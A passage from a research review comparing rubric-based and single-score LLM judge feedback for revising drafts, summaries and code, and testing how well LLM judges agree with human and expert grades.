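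A single score was less reliable when the judge had to apply it to unfinished answers. In beam search, the writer produces several continuations of an answer line by line, and the judge decides which to keep. With the largest search, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.0 or 54.8 on the science questions, depending on the judge, compared with 55.1 when it answered without beam search.

### Revising instructions instead of answers

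A revision loop can also revise the instructions that produce the drafts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with an agent's "skill", a set of written instructions for carrying out a task. Llama 3.1 8B used the skill to peer-review ten scientific papers, and the system graded its reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, including a penalty for misrepresenting the paper's facts. The system then turned the failed criteria into feedback for another model, which rewrote the skill. Each verdict in their framework comes with an explanation, so the experiment tests several criteria combined with a critique.

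| Instructions for the reviewer | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| One vague line | 0.47 |
| The vague line after one revision | 0.85 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 |

The revised skill was roughly as good as the experts' version on this rubric, since their uncertainty intervals overlap. The skill scored 0.86 when GPT-5.4 rewrote it instead of Gemini-3-Flash. When a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored new reviews, the improvement was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the experts' version scored 0.78.

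The smaller gain under a second grader is a reason for some caution about the original 38-point rise. The loop had used Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts to rewrite the skill, and the same model then graded the result with the same rubric. But the reviews were also new, so the difference could partly be chance. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the improved skill as closely tied to the rubric and the model. Some factual problems also remained.

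Knowing which criteria failed probably helps more when revising instructions than when revising a single draft, because one unclear instruction can cause the same fault in every review. But the experiment had no group that received only a single score, so it doesn't measure how much this knowledge helps compared with a single score.

### Overall feedback against feedback by criterion

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, did include overall feedback. They compared three ways of producing a text: accepting the first draft, revising it after general comments on the whole draft, and revising it after a review against a rubric that language models had written for that request. They used existing models as the writers, without training them for the test. Rubric-guided revision allowed up to four revisions and stopped early once the draft reached 90% of the maximum rubric score.

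The review scores each criterion and comments on strengths and possible improvements. In the table of formats, the two kinds of feedback are an overall judgement with a critique and several criteria with a critique. Both are in the same column, and *RefineBench* lacks a comparison of this kind.

The test used WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests ranging from academic work to advertising. The published scores cover seven writers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

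| Writer | First draft | Overall feedback | Rubric feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Rubric feedback beat overall feedback for every writer, by 0.02 to 0.05, with an average lead of just under 0.04. Overall feedback had no effect on average, since two writers improved by 0.01, two got worse by 0.01 and three stayed the same. The lead is modest, but all of the average improvement from revision came from rubric feedback.

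Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. LongCat-Flash-Chat's score rose from 0.839 without revision to 0.881 with a limit of three rounds, 0.890 with five and 0.894 with ten. Hammar and colleagues also found that gains levelled off with code, while the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

WritingBench may favour rubric feedback. A critic model rates each text from 1 to 10 against the benchmark's own criteria, which are separate from the rubric that guides the revision. This avoids the direct overlap in *RefineBench*. But both sets of criteria describe what a good response to the same request should contain, so a writer that revises to meet one set is likely to satisfy much of the other. General comments might improve a text's rhythm or originality without helping it meet any of the criteria.

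The scores by subject are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Rubric feedback outscored overall feedback by an average of 0.05 on academic and engineering texts and 0.03 on literature and art, where I would expect written criteria to capture less of what readers value.

A direct check would ask readers which version they prefer overall, without giving them criteria. Zhao and colleagues had four experts grade texts, but these were the output of newly trained models, and the experts used the benchmark's criteria.

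### A test that doesn't grade with criteria

Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's rubric. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test revision on tasks where a model writes code that calls several tools, for example to plan a trip. Such code can run without an error message and still be wrong. In one example, a model looks for a hotel without a pool by entering "-pool" as a preference, which the booking tool doesn't support. The judge marks the relevant rubric item as failed and suggests searching for hotels with a gym, then filtering out those with a pool. The next version does this, and the judge gives it full marks.

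The final code runs only once, and it succeeds if it produces the correct value. A single attempt without any revision succeeded 62% of the time, averaged over seven models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers then compared choosing among five drafts with revising for up to five rounds, and varied the rubric:

| Success rate | Choosing among five drafts | Revising |
|---|---|---|
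| No rubric | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| One rubric for all tasks | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| A rubric written for each task | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Revising from free-form criticism without a rubric, as in Self-Refine, produced worse code than a single attempt for five of the seven models. Revising with a general rubric produced clearly better code than free-form criticism for six models, but the gain for Gemma-4-26B was an insignificant 0.02. Rubrics written for each task improved the code further for every model.

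The two columns support the earlier argument that choosing and repairing need different information. Writing a new rubric for each task added only 0.01 when the system used it to choose a draft, but 0.08 when the model used it to revise. Choosing requires the judge's scores to rank all the drafts correctly, which the two smaller open models didn't manage, whereas revising mainly requires the judge to identify faults and recognise when none are left. Revision with GPT-4.1 took 30 seconds per task, while choosing among five drafts with a task-specific rubric took 2.6 times as long and succeeded less often.

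The advantage disappeared on API-Bank, a benchmark made up mostly of single tool calls, which leave few connections between tools to get wrong. It reversed when the documentation gave the wrong parameter names, because the judge based its criteria on that documentation and misled the writer. A judge from another company did about as well as the writer's own model (0.861 and 0.852 with GPT-4.1 as the writer), so the gains don't seem to depend on a model approving its own work.

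### Holding the critique constant

The rise from 0.64 to 0.78 is from free-form criticism to criticism by criterion, so both conditions are in the column with a critique. It is the cleanest evidence among these experiments that criteria help a reviser, because the outcome is determined by running the code. But besides adding criteria, the rubric condition gave the writer a reason and a suggested repair for each failed item, as well as the rubric itself. In *RefineBench*, seeing the checklist helped more than the verdicts did, and the same could be true here.

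The further rise to 0.86 comes from a more closely controlled comparison, in which LeVine and colleagues kept the loop, the pass-or-fail format and the scoring the same. Both conditions used several criteria, however, and differed in how specific those criteria were. Zhao and colleagues did compare an overall judgement with several criteria, but the comments also changed.

None of these experiments varies only the number of criteria while keeping the critique fixed. A fairly simple experiment could do this. A judge would comment on each draft, then one group of revisers would receive the comments with an overall score, and another would receive the same comments with a verdict on each criterion. If the comments already name every fault, the verdicts might add very little.

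Even then, criteria could be useful at an earlier stage, by making the judge look for faults it would otherwise miss. Testing this would require two judges, one with a rubric and one without, both writing ordinary prose of the same length, and revisers who never see the rubric. Zhang and colleagues built most of this arrangement but left out the judge without a rubric.

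## Experiments on revising for several criteria at once

Fixing one fault in a draft can create another. Trimming a summary may remove a fact that readers need, and a reviser who restores the fact may misstate it. Summarisation is a good task for studying these conflicts because researchers have measured how faithfulness, completeness and conciseness change when a model revises for one of them and when it revises for all three.

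### How one edit changes three scores

FineSurE, the evaluator behind the percentages in the Ebola example, has nine possible labels for a sentence: seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error". For a summary with N sentences and a list of M key facts, Song and colleagues calculate:

Faithfulness = sentences labelled "no error" / N

Completeness = key facts that match at least one sentence / M

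Conciseness = sentences that match at least one key fact / N

The table applies the formulas to Summary A and to three possible revisions of it. Summary A has three sentences and gives 2014 as the year the vaccine was approved.

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2/3 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/3 = 100% | 82% |
| Correct the year | 3/3 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% | 100% |
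| Delete the false sentence | 2/2 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% | 2/2 = 100% | 87% |
| Add "The article deals with two diseases." | 3/4 = 75% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/4 = 75% | 77% |

Deleting the false sentence makes the summary fully faithful, but it also removes the news that the FDA approved a vaccine. The average still rises, so a loop that uses only the average would accept this revision. Adding a pointless sentence raises faithfulness without correcting anything, because the false sentence is now one of four instead of one of three.

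Completeness and conciseness conflict less under these formulas than their names suggest. Conciseness here doesn't measure length, so adding a sentence that supplies a missing key fact can raise both scores. The conflict appears when few key facts are missing. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) examines 13,348 summaries and finds that the trade-off between the two scores gets stronger as they rise. Among the best combinations, with completeness of at least 94% and conciseness of at least 89%, each extra point of completeness went with a loss of about 1.8 points of conciseness, or 1 point with a different evaluator. These figures compare different summaries, not successive versions of the same one, but they suggest that a reviser can improve both scores until a draft is already good.

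### Feedback on one criterion or on three

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, tested seven ways of revising the summaries in UniSumEval, which nine summarisation systems wrote for documents from nine domains. The reviser was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The feedback came from FineSurE, run on a Llama model of the same size, and consisted of up to three lists: sentences that are inconsistent with the document, key facts that the summary leaves out, and sentences that convey no key fact. The reviser had to reason about the feedback and then rewrite the summary. The pipelines differed in how it received the lists:

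- One criterion: the reviser sees one list and rewrites the summary once. There are three versions, one for each criterion.
- Three in sequence, without memory: the reviser rewrites the summary for faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. Each step is a new session that starts from the latest version.
- Three in sequence, with memory: the order is the same, but all three steps take place in one conversation.
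- Three at once: the reviser sees all three lists in one prompt and rewrites the summary once.
- ReFeed: the reviser also sees all three lists at once, but Yun and colleagues have trained it to question them.

The lists contain no explanations, so going from one list to three changes the number of criteria but not the form of the feedback. This comparison still does not test criteria against a single overall score, because even the shortest feedback names a criterion and points to particular faults.

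FineSurE, this time run on GPT-4o, graded the results:

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| Three in sequence, without memory | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
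| Three in sequence, with memory | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
| Three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

Feedback on conciseness alone raised conciseness by 9.9 points but lowered completeness by 2.2 and faithfulness by 1.3, although the drop in faithfulness could be due to chance. Every pipeline with three criteria improved all three scores.

Completeness feedback alone did too, and its average of 73.8 was higher than that of every multi-criteria pipeline without special training. The formulas probably explain part of this, since each true sentence that adds a missing key fact can raise all three percentages. Completeness also had the most room to improve. The gain on completeness fell from 15.6 points to 9.6 when the other two lists were added, so they seem to have diverted the reviser from it.

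This weakens the case for passing every verdict to the reviser, but not the case for judging the criteria separately, because an overall score of 67 would not have shown that completeness was the problem. The ranking also depends on the equal weights in the average. Giving all three lists at once produced summaries that were 4.6 points better on conciseness, 6.0 worse on completeness and 0.3 worse on faithfulness. Someone who weights conciseness at least 1.4 times as heavily as each of the other criteria would prefer them.

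Feedback on three criteria at once and feedback on completeness alone produce similar scores, and which one leads depends on the evaluator. When Yun and colleagues ran FineSurE on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, feedback on all three criteria scored 69.7 and completeness feedback alone scored 69.5. With G-Eval, which rates each criterion from 1 to 5, completeness feedback alone led by 3.90 to 3.83.

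A system could also use the separate scores to pick the criterion on which each draft most needs improvement. Yun and colleagues didn't test this, but *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. Its evaluator writes questions about the document and counts how many the summary answers, which gives a coverage score. It then writes questions about the summary and checks the summary's answers against the document, which gives a consistency score. The reviser works on coverage until that score reaches a threshold, and then on consistency.

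Coverage rose in all five collections of summaries that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Consistency rose in four, though barely in one of them, and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 in the fifth, which contained summaries of long scientific papers. When they looked only at summaries of these papers that had started with low consistency, both scores rose, consistency from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of that rise would probably have occurred without any revision. The score is based on only four to ten questions, so a group chosen for low scores includes summaries that scored low by chance and would do better on a second test.

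### Training a reviser to question its feedback

To create ReFeed's training data, Yun and colleagues had 13 models summarise documents from seven datasets and graded the summaries with FineSurE. They then gave each summary and its feedback to a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview, along with the best-scoring summary of the same document. They instructed it to consider the three criteria together, to backtrack if a change for one criterion hurt another, and to check whether the feedback was right. They kept the cases in which the rewrite contained no factual errors and improved all three scores, and trained the small Llama model on about 7,700 of them. At test time, the trained model works without a best-scoring summary.

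ReFeed scored 2.6 points higher on faithfulness and 4.0 higher on completeness than the untrained model that saw all three lists, and almost the same on conciseness. Three postgraduate students checked revisions for 15% of the documents and ranked the pipelines similarly. By their judgements, ReFeed averaged 76.7, the pipeline that used three criteria at once averaged 72.5, and the two sequential pipelines averaged 69.2 and 69.3. The students didn't assess any of the single-criterion pipelines, so there is no human check on how well completeness feedback alone did.

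It is hard to tell how much of ReFeed's improvement comes from questioning the feedback. Yun and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary reasoning about the three lists, and it did worse than the untrained one, so training on just any reasoning about feedback isn't enough. However, the examples for this comparison also came without the best summaries and the definitions of factual errors, so ReFeed may have done better because its examples drew on more information.

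### The order and accuracy of the feedback

The two sequential pipelines always ended with conciseness, which put completeness at a disadvantage because the last trim can delete what an earlier step added. Yun and colleagues therefore varied the order, using more accurate feedback from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Without memory, completeness was 63.2 when its feedback came last and 55.3 when conciseness came last, a difference of 7.9 points. Completeness varied by 4.8 points with memory, 1.5 with all lists in one prompt, and 0.5 for ReFeed. Part of ReFeed's stability came from shuffling the order of the criteria in its training data, since a version trained without shuffling varied by 1.5 points.

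Much of the apparent weakness of sequential revision comes from the order of the criteria. With conciseness last, the pipeline without memory averaged 73.3 over the three scores, against 75.5 for a single prompt that listed the criteria the same way. With completeness last, the averages were nearly equal, at 76.1 and 76.0. So a designer who has to revise in steps should probably leave the weakest criterion until last.

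Yun and colleagues also compared feedback from the large and small Llama models to measure the effect of inaccurate verdicts. With the less accurate feedback, the untrained model that received all three lists scored 3.2 points lower on faithfulness, 4.0 lower on completeness and 1.2 lower on conciseness. ReFeed's scores fell by 1.9, 2.5 and 0.6. A wrong verdict on one criterion can also lower the score on another. If the judge wrongly lists a sentence as containing no key fact, a reviser that follows the feedback deletes it, and completeness falls. In one of their examples, ReFeed rejects such feedback and keeps the content.

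ReFeed's training also helps less when the feedback is better. ReFeed's average was 1.5 points above that of completeness feedback alone with the small judge, but only 0.4 points above it with the large one (77.0 against 76.6).

### Methods that revise only for faithfulness

Many earlier systems for improving summaries tried only to remove factual errors. DCR ("detect, critique, refine"), from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), first finds the sentences with errors, then explains each error and suggests a correction, and finally rewrites the summary. ACUEval, another method from 2024, looks for errors in individual factual claims instead of whole sentences.

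When Yun and colleagues ran both methods with the same small Llama model, DCR raised faithfulness by 3.2 points and lowered completeness by 3.6, while ACUEval raised faithfulness by 2.8 and lowered completeness by 2.6. ACUEval also improved conciseness by 5.5 points. DCR barely changed conciseness, so its average stayed at 66.9. Some of the loss in completeness may come from deleting sentences that needed only a small correction, as in the Ebola example. DCR might do better with a specialised critic, since its developers got larger improvements after training one. But its written critiques did not protect completeness here, presumably because they covered only faithfulness.

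### Stronger revisers

The ReFeed results come from one small reviser and one kind of text. The feedback and the grades also both came from FineSurE, although different models ran it. Any weakness in FineSurE's definitions, such as ignoring sentence length, would therefore affect both. ReFeed's training examples also had to score well on the same measures. The students independently checked the judging, but they used the same definitions.

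Newer models are much better at satisfying several requirements together. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks such as reaching an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. A program reported every remaining violation after each draft, and the model could revise up to eight times. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Yun and colleagues used, eventually satisfied all the constraints in 75.8% of cases on average, compared with between 21% and 46% for other models of similar size. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. In most of the failures across all models, the model returned to a draft it had already produced.

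A stronger reviser would therefore probably do less accidental damage to a summary, but it can't remove a real conflict between criteria. The tasks in this test have solutions that meet every constraint, whereas a summary already dense with key facts may become more complete only by becoming less concise.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) also found that model size matters when a model uses a judge's feedback to revise its list of a scientific paper's limitations. The feedback raised Llama 3 8B's precision (+8.2) but lowered its recall (−12.6), because the model refined its existing points instead of adding new ones. A stronger model improved on nearly every quality measure after one round of feedback, but further rounds added little and sometimes made the output worse.

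### Conflicts in other tasks

When frontier models revise a draft, they still break parts that worked. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 842 revisions in instruction-following, specialist reasoning and programming tasks. They found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they no longer met a criterion that the previous draft had met. This happened mostly in the instruction-following and specialist reasoning tasks, where an answer has to meet many criteria at once, and less often in programming.

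Yen and colleagues also tested whether a critic needs to know the criteria. On the specialist reasoning tasks, when the critic couldn't see the rubric, models eventually met 36.8% of the criteria that their first answer had failed. That was about the same as when they started afresh each time (36.5%) or were told only that the answer had failed (34.4%). When the critic could see the rubric, they met 73.8%. Both critics wrote comments, so the rubric made the difference. But, as with the checklists in *RefineBench*, the rubric may have given away parts of the answer. The percentage also counts only criteria that failed at first, so it doesn't show how many others the revisions broke.

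It is unclear how much of its own history a reviser should see. In ReFeed's sequential pipelines, memory lowered the average slightly, from 71.6 to 70.7. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation after Llama 3.1 8B started repeating drafts, the model's chance of producing something new in the next step rose by 42 points, but its chance of eventually succeeding rose by only 11. Yen and colleagues found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary made little difference in programming but lowered success on medical questions by 14.4 points.

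Conflicts also arise when models translate mathematical proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, gave models feedback on one criterion at a time. Feedback on whether the translation preserved the logic, represented the mathematics correctly or was clear and concise could improve the criterion it addressed, but all three kinds made Lean less likely to accept the proof. Feedback on clarity and concision also improved mathematical correctness more than feedback on correctness itself did. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), which studies medical editing, likewise found that feedback on one quality sometimes helped another, while adding more evaluations could make some qualities worse.

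The Lean researchers address this by keeping a revision only if it raises the total score, which is close to zero for any proof that Lean rejects. When models revised repeatedly without this rule, the scores of two small specialised models fluctuated over six rounds, and GPT-5.4 improved much less than it did in the full process. The full process also generates new candidates, so the rule may not explain all of the difference. The total can also rise while one criterion gets worse. When one model chose the highest-scoring of 64 candidates instead of 8 on the harder problem set, the share of accepted proofs rose from 43% to 89%, but the score for mathematical correctness fell from 84% to 73%.

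Some of the damage is temporary if the loop continues. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) follows models as they repeatedly repair infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. Repairs sometimes introduced new security faults. Of the faults that the loop later corrected, it corrected 80.4% in the next round. A loop that rechecks only the criterion it just repaired, or stops as soon as that criterion passes, would miss these corrections.

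## Studies of agreement with expert and human judgement

A revision loop depends on its judge, so researchers also test judges on their own, by comparing their results with grades or choices that people have made. They call the human judgement the gold label and measure agreement with it in several ways:

- Error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the gold label. Dividing it by the length of the scale gives the normalised error. On a scale from 1 to 6, a normalised error of 0.12 means that the judge misses by 0.6 of a grade on average.
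- Correlation shows whether the judge's grades rise and fall with people's grades. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. A judge that marks every draft one point too low can still have a correlation of 1.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same output as people do. Guessing gives 50%.

If the gold label is an overall grade, the comparison can favour a judge that also gives an overall grade. The Ebola summary, for example, was complete, brief and polite but had the wrong year, and its ratings were 2 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else. If an expert gave it 2 out of 5 overall because of the wrong year, a judge could get all four ratings right and still be off by almost two points, because their weighted average is 3.9. That error comes entirely from the weights, and a reviser who sees the separate ratings doesn't need the weights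 to find the fault. The judge would therefore be an excellent guide for revision despite its poor agreement with the expert.

### The whole rubric in one prompt

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods for RAND, an American research organisation. They ran them on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using four datasets with expert grades:

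- PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, each with one overall grade from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench has answers to harmful requests. Three people decided whether each answer complied, which gives a total from 0 to 3.
- BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions. Each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items worth one point each.
- TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, with grades from 0 to 6.

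The simplest method puts the whole rubric into one prompt and gets one grade. Two other methods judge criteria separately. On BioTAQ and TwistDNA, the judge checks one item per call and the system adds up the points. On PERSUADE and HarmBench, a language model first breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights. In the fourth method, a language model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the fifth, an optimisation program called DSPy searches for a better prompt.

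GPT-4.1's normalised error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders, which, like GPT-4.1, had the whole rubric in one prompt. On HarmBench, its error was 0.098, compared with 0.346 for Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. On TwistDNA, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.129 for the very small GPT-4.1 nano. These gains come from using better models, so they don't show how best to present the criteria.

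The appendix of the RAND report allows a comparison of methods on the same model. Each cell below gives the normalised error with the whole rubric in one prompt, followed by the error with separate judging:

| | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
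| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

Scoring with a single prompt had the lower error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. On the essays, the difference was at most about a fifth of a grade. It was much larger on HarmBench, where people had judged only whether the model carried out the harmful request. A refusal counts as a no, but a weighted average of nine subcriteria can still give it partial credit, which probably explains some of the error.

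The weights are another likely cause. The algorithm fitted them to 85 synthetic examples, which a language model had written to deserve particular grades. With the same number of criteria and subcriteria, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had errors of 0.110 and 0.180. Synthetic essays may be easier to grade, but Dev and colleagues also suspect that the method fitted them too closely, which would mean that bad weights, rather than bad verdicts, caused part of its poor result.

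Results from one of the rewritten rubrics suggest that a judge can give several verdicts without losing much accuracy. The detailed version of the essay rubric uses a single prompt to make the judge rate five qualities, such as evidence and organisation, and then apply rules to reach a grade. Averaged over the five models, its error was 0.135, compared with 0.129 for the original rubric and 0.156 for separate judging. It did this well even though two of its rules conflict. An essay with any quality at the lowest level gets a 1, but the rule for a 2 also requires at least one quality at that level. On HarmBench, however, rewriting the rubric raised the error to at least 0.436 for every model.

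The winning method used written criteria. The essay rubric describes the critical thinking, evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar expected at each grade from 1 to 6. The judge read the whole rubric and returned one number, much as the MT-Bench prompt lists six qualities but produces one result. The RAND study is therefore evidence against judging criteria separately. It can't show whether judges do better or worse without criteria, because every method included them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

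### Criteria from a model answer

Judging criteria separately did much better in a study of legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that starts from a gold answer, which is a correct answer with requirements for what a response must contain. A language model turns the requirements into criteria, and recall is the share of these that the response satisfies. The model also splits the response into factual elements, and precision is the share of these that the gold answer supports. Nobody has to write a rubric by hand, but about 12% of the extracted criteria needed expert correction.

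DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the judgement of legal experts. A judge that gave each response a single rating reached 0.35, and traditional automatic metrics reached 0.12. According to *Thomson* (2026), a later paper from DeCE's developers, the four experts each had at least ten years of legal practice or academic experience. The comparison uses F2, a standard way of combining precision P and recall R that gives more weight to recall:

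F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If each sentence counts as one element, Summary A of the Ebola article has a precision of 67%, a recall of 80% and an F2 score of 0.77. With the two percentages swapped, F2 would be 0.69, because missing a required point lowers the score more than adding a false one. This weighting may suit legal research, where an overlooked exception can ruin the advice, but it would be an odd choice for a news summary.

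The gold answer could account for part of DeCE's lead, if the judge giving a single rating made less use of it. An earlier paper, *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), tested the effect of removing such an answer. It defined twelve skills, including factuality, completeness and readability, and had judges score each response on the three that its instruction most required. On 200 instructions, GPT-4's rank correlation with ten human labellers was 0.680 when it scored the skills separately and 0.641 when it gave an overall score. Removing the reference answer from GPT-4's prompt lowered the correlation from 0.680 to 0.516, about four times the effect of scoring skills separately. Having GPT-4 score without first writing an explanation lowered it from 0.680 to 0.634, so the explanation mattered about as much as the separate scores.

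*FLASK* also shows how gold labels can favour separate criteria. The human labellers had scored each skill, so the researchers copied the judge's overall score to every skill before calculating the correlation. If a person gives an answer 5 for factuality, 3 for completeness and 1 for readability, an overall score of 3 copied to all three can't match those differences. Given this disadvantage, the gain from scoring skills separately was small for GPT-4, whose correlation rose by 0.04. Two weaker judges gained more, 0.08 for Claude and 0.06 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 gained nothing on another measure of correlation. Finer criteria did make judges less likely to change a score when a model had padded an answer without changing its content.

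*SCAN* (2025), a framework for assessing what models can do, separates some of these effects with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The judge's accuracy was 56.9% when it scored answers directly and 61.3% when it first split the task into several metrics. Choosing the metrics after comparing answers from different models raised accuracy to 64.7%, and adding baseline answers raised it to 69.6%. Splitting alone therefore produced about a third of the total improvement.

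The type of task helps explain why DeCE and the RAND study reach different results. A judge can check much of a legal answer point by point, but an essay's grade also depends on how well its parts work together. The gold labels also differ. PERSUADE's experts gave one overall grade, which suits a judge that does the same, while DeCE's F2 score rewards accuracy and coverage, which the method measures directly.

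BioTAQ shows that the strength of the judge matters too. Its gold labels are sums of points for separate items, which should favour judging each item separately. Doing so reduced the error for the three weaker models but raised it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The five models' errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 with all items in one prompt, and from 0.136 to 0.155 with one item per call. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep track of many items at once. This reason for splitting a rubric should become less important as models improve. The dataset has only 48 answers, so some of these differences could be chance.

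### Single-score reward models and rubrics

A reward model's scores have no fixed meaning across prompts, so benchmarks test whether it ranks two answers to the same prompt the way people do. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare rubrics with Skywork, a leading reward model.

The paper's own method learns its criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers with known preferences. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria, concentrating on pairs that the current criteria fail to separate clearly. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria from the bank. A judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, then compares two answers on each criterion, and the method adds up the results with learned weights.

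| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Skywork | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a self-written rubric | Support Vector Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 tests | 90.3 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 95.7 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 96.7 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 72.4 |
| Factuality | 84.5 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 80.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 64.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 81.9 |
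| RubricBench (not in the average) | 61.0 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |

Skywork had the best average, although it has only 8 billion parameters and the judge has 120 billion. It had a clear lead on safety because its developers trained it on preference data specifically about safety. The learned rubrics also did worse on safety than the same judge without a rubric, so they seem to have steered the judge away from correct judgements it would have made without them.

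Skywork scored 17.8 points lower than the learned rubrics on precise instruction following. A judge can check the requirements in such instructions one by one, while a reward model has to reflect any violation in one overall score. For a revision loop, this suggests using a single score to choose among drafts when there is a well-trained reward model for the task, and checking exact requirements separately.

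A judge can be less accurate with a rubric it writes itself than with no rubric. Self-written rubrics lowered average accuracy from 87.0% to 78.5% and helped only slightly on precise instruction following. Sun and colleagues think such rubrics rely on general qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that both answers in a close pair already have.

RubricBench gives a very different result because its designers selected pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. With human-written rubrics for each prompt, GPT-OSS-120B ranked 83.1% of these pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% without a rubric. The gain on ordinary pairs would probably be smaller. When judges wrote their own rubrics, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell from 63.7% to 57.6% for the large Qwen3.5 model.

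When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected criteria but replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, only slightly above Skywork. Predicting which answer people prefer therefore requires knowing how much they care about each criterion, as well as how each answer does on it. The learned and human-written rubrics had similar accuracy, but on 26.8% of pairs one was right and the other wrong.

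### When a checklist helps

Few systems have preference data to learn their criteria from, and many have a language model write a checklist instead. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges need a checklist every time. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and eight models served as judges. With a checklist, the judge answered yes, no or "not applicable" to every item and then gave its own final result, without a formula for combining the answers.

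They first ran each evaluation ten times without a checklist. They then added a checklist only where the results varied by more than a set amount, reasoning that an inconsistent judge needs more guidance. On 885 pairs of answers, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. On 250 answers graded from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

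The gold labels may partly explain this. Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the correlation between their individual grades was only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. When annotators agree so little on grades, even an excellent judge can't closely match their rounded average, and a real improvement is hard to detect.

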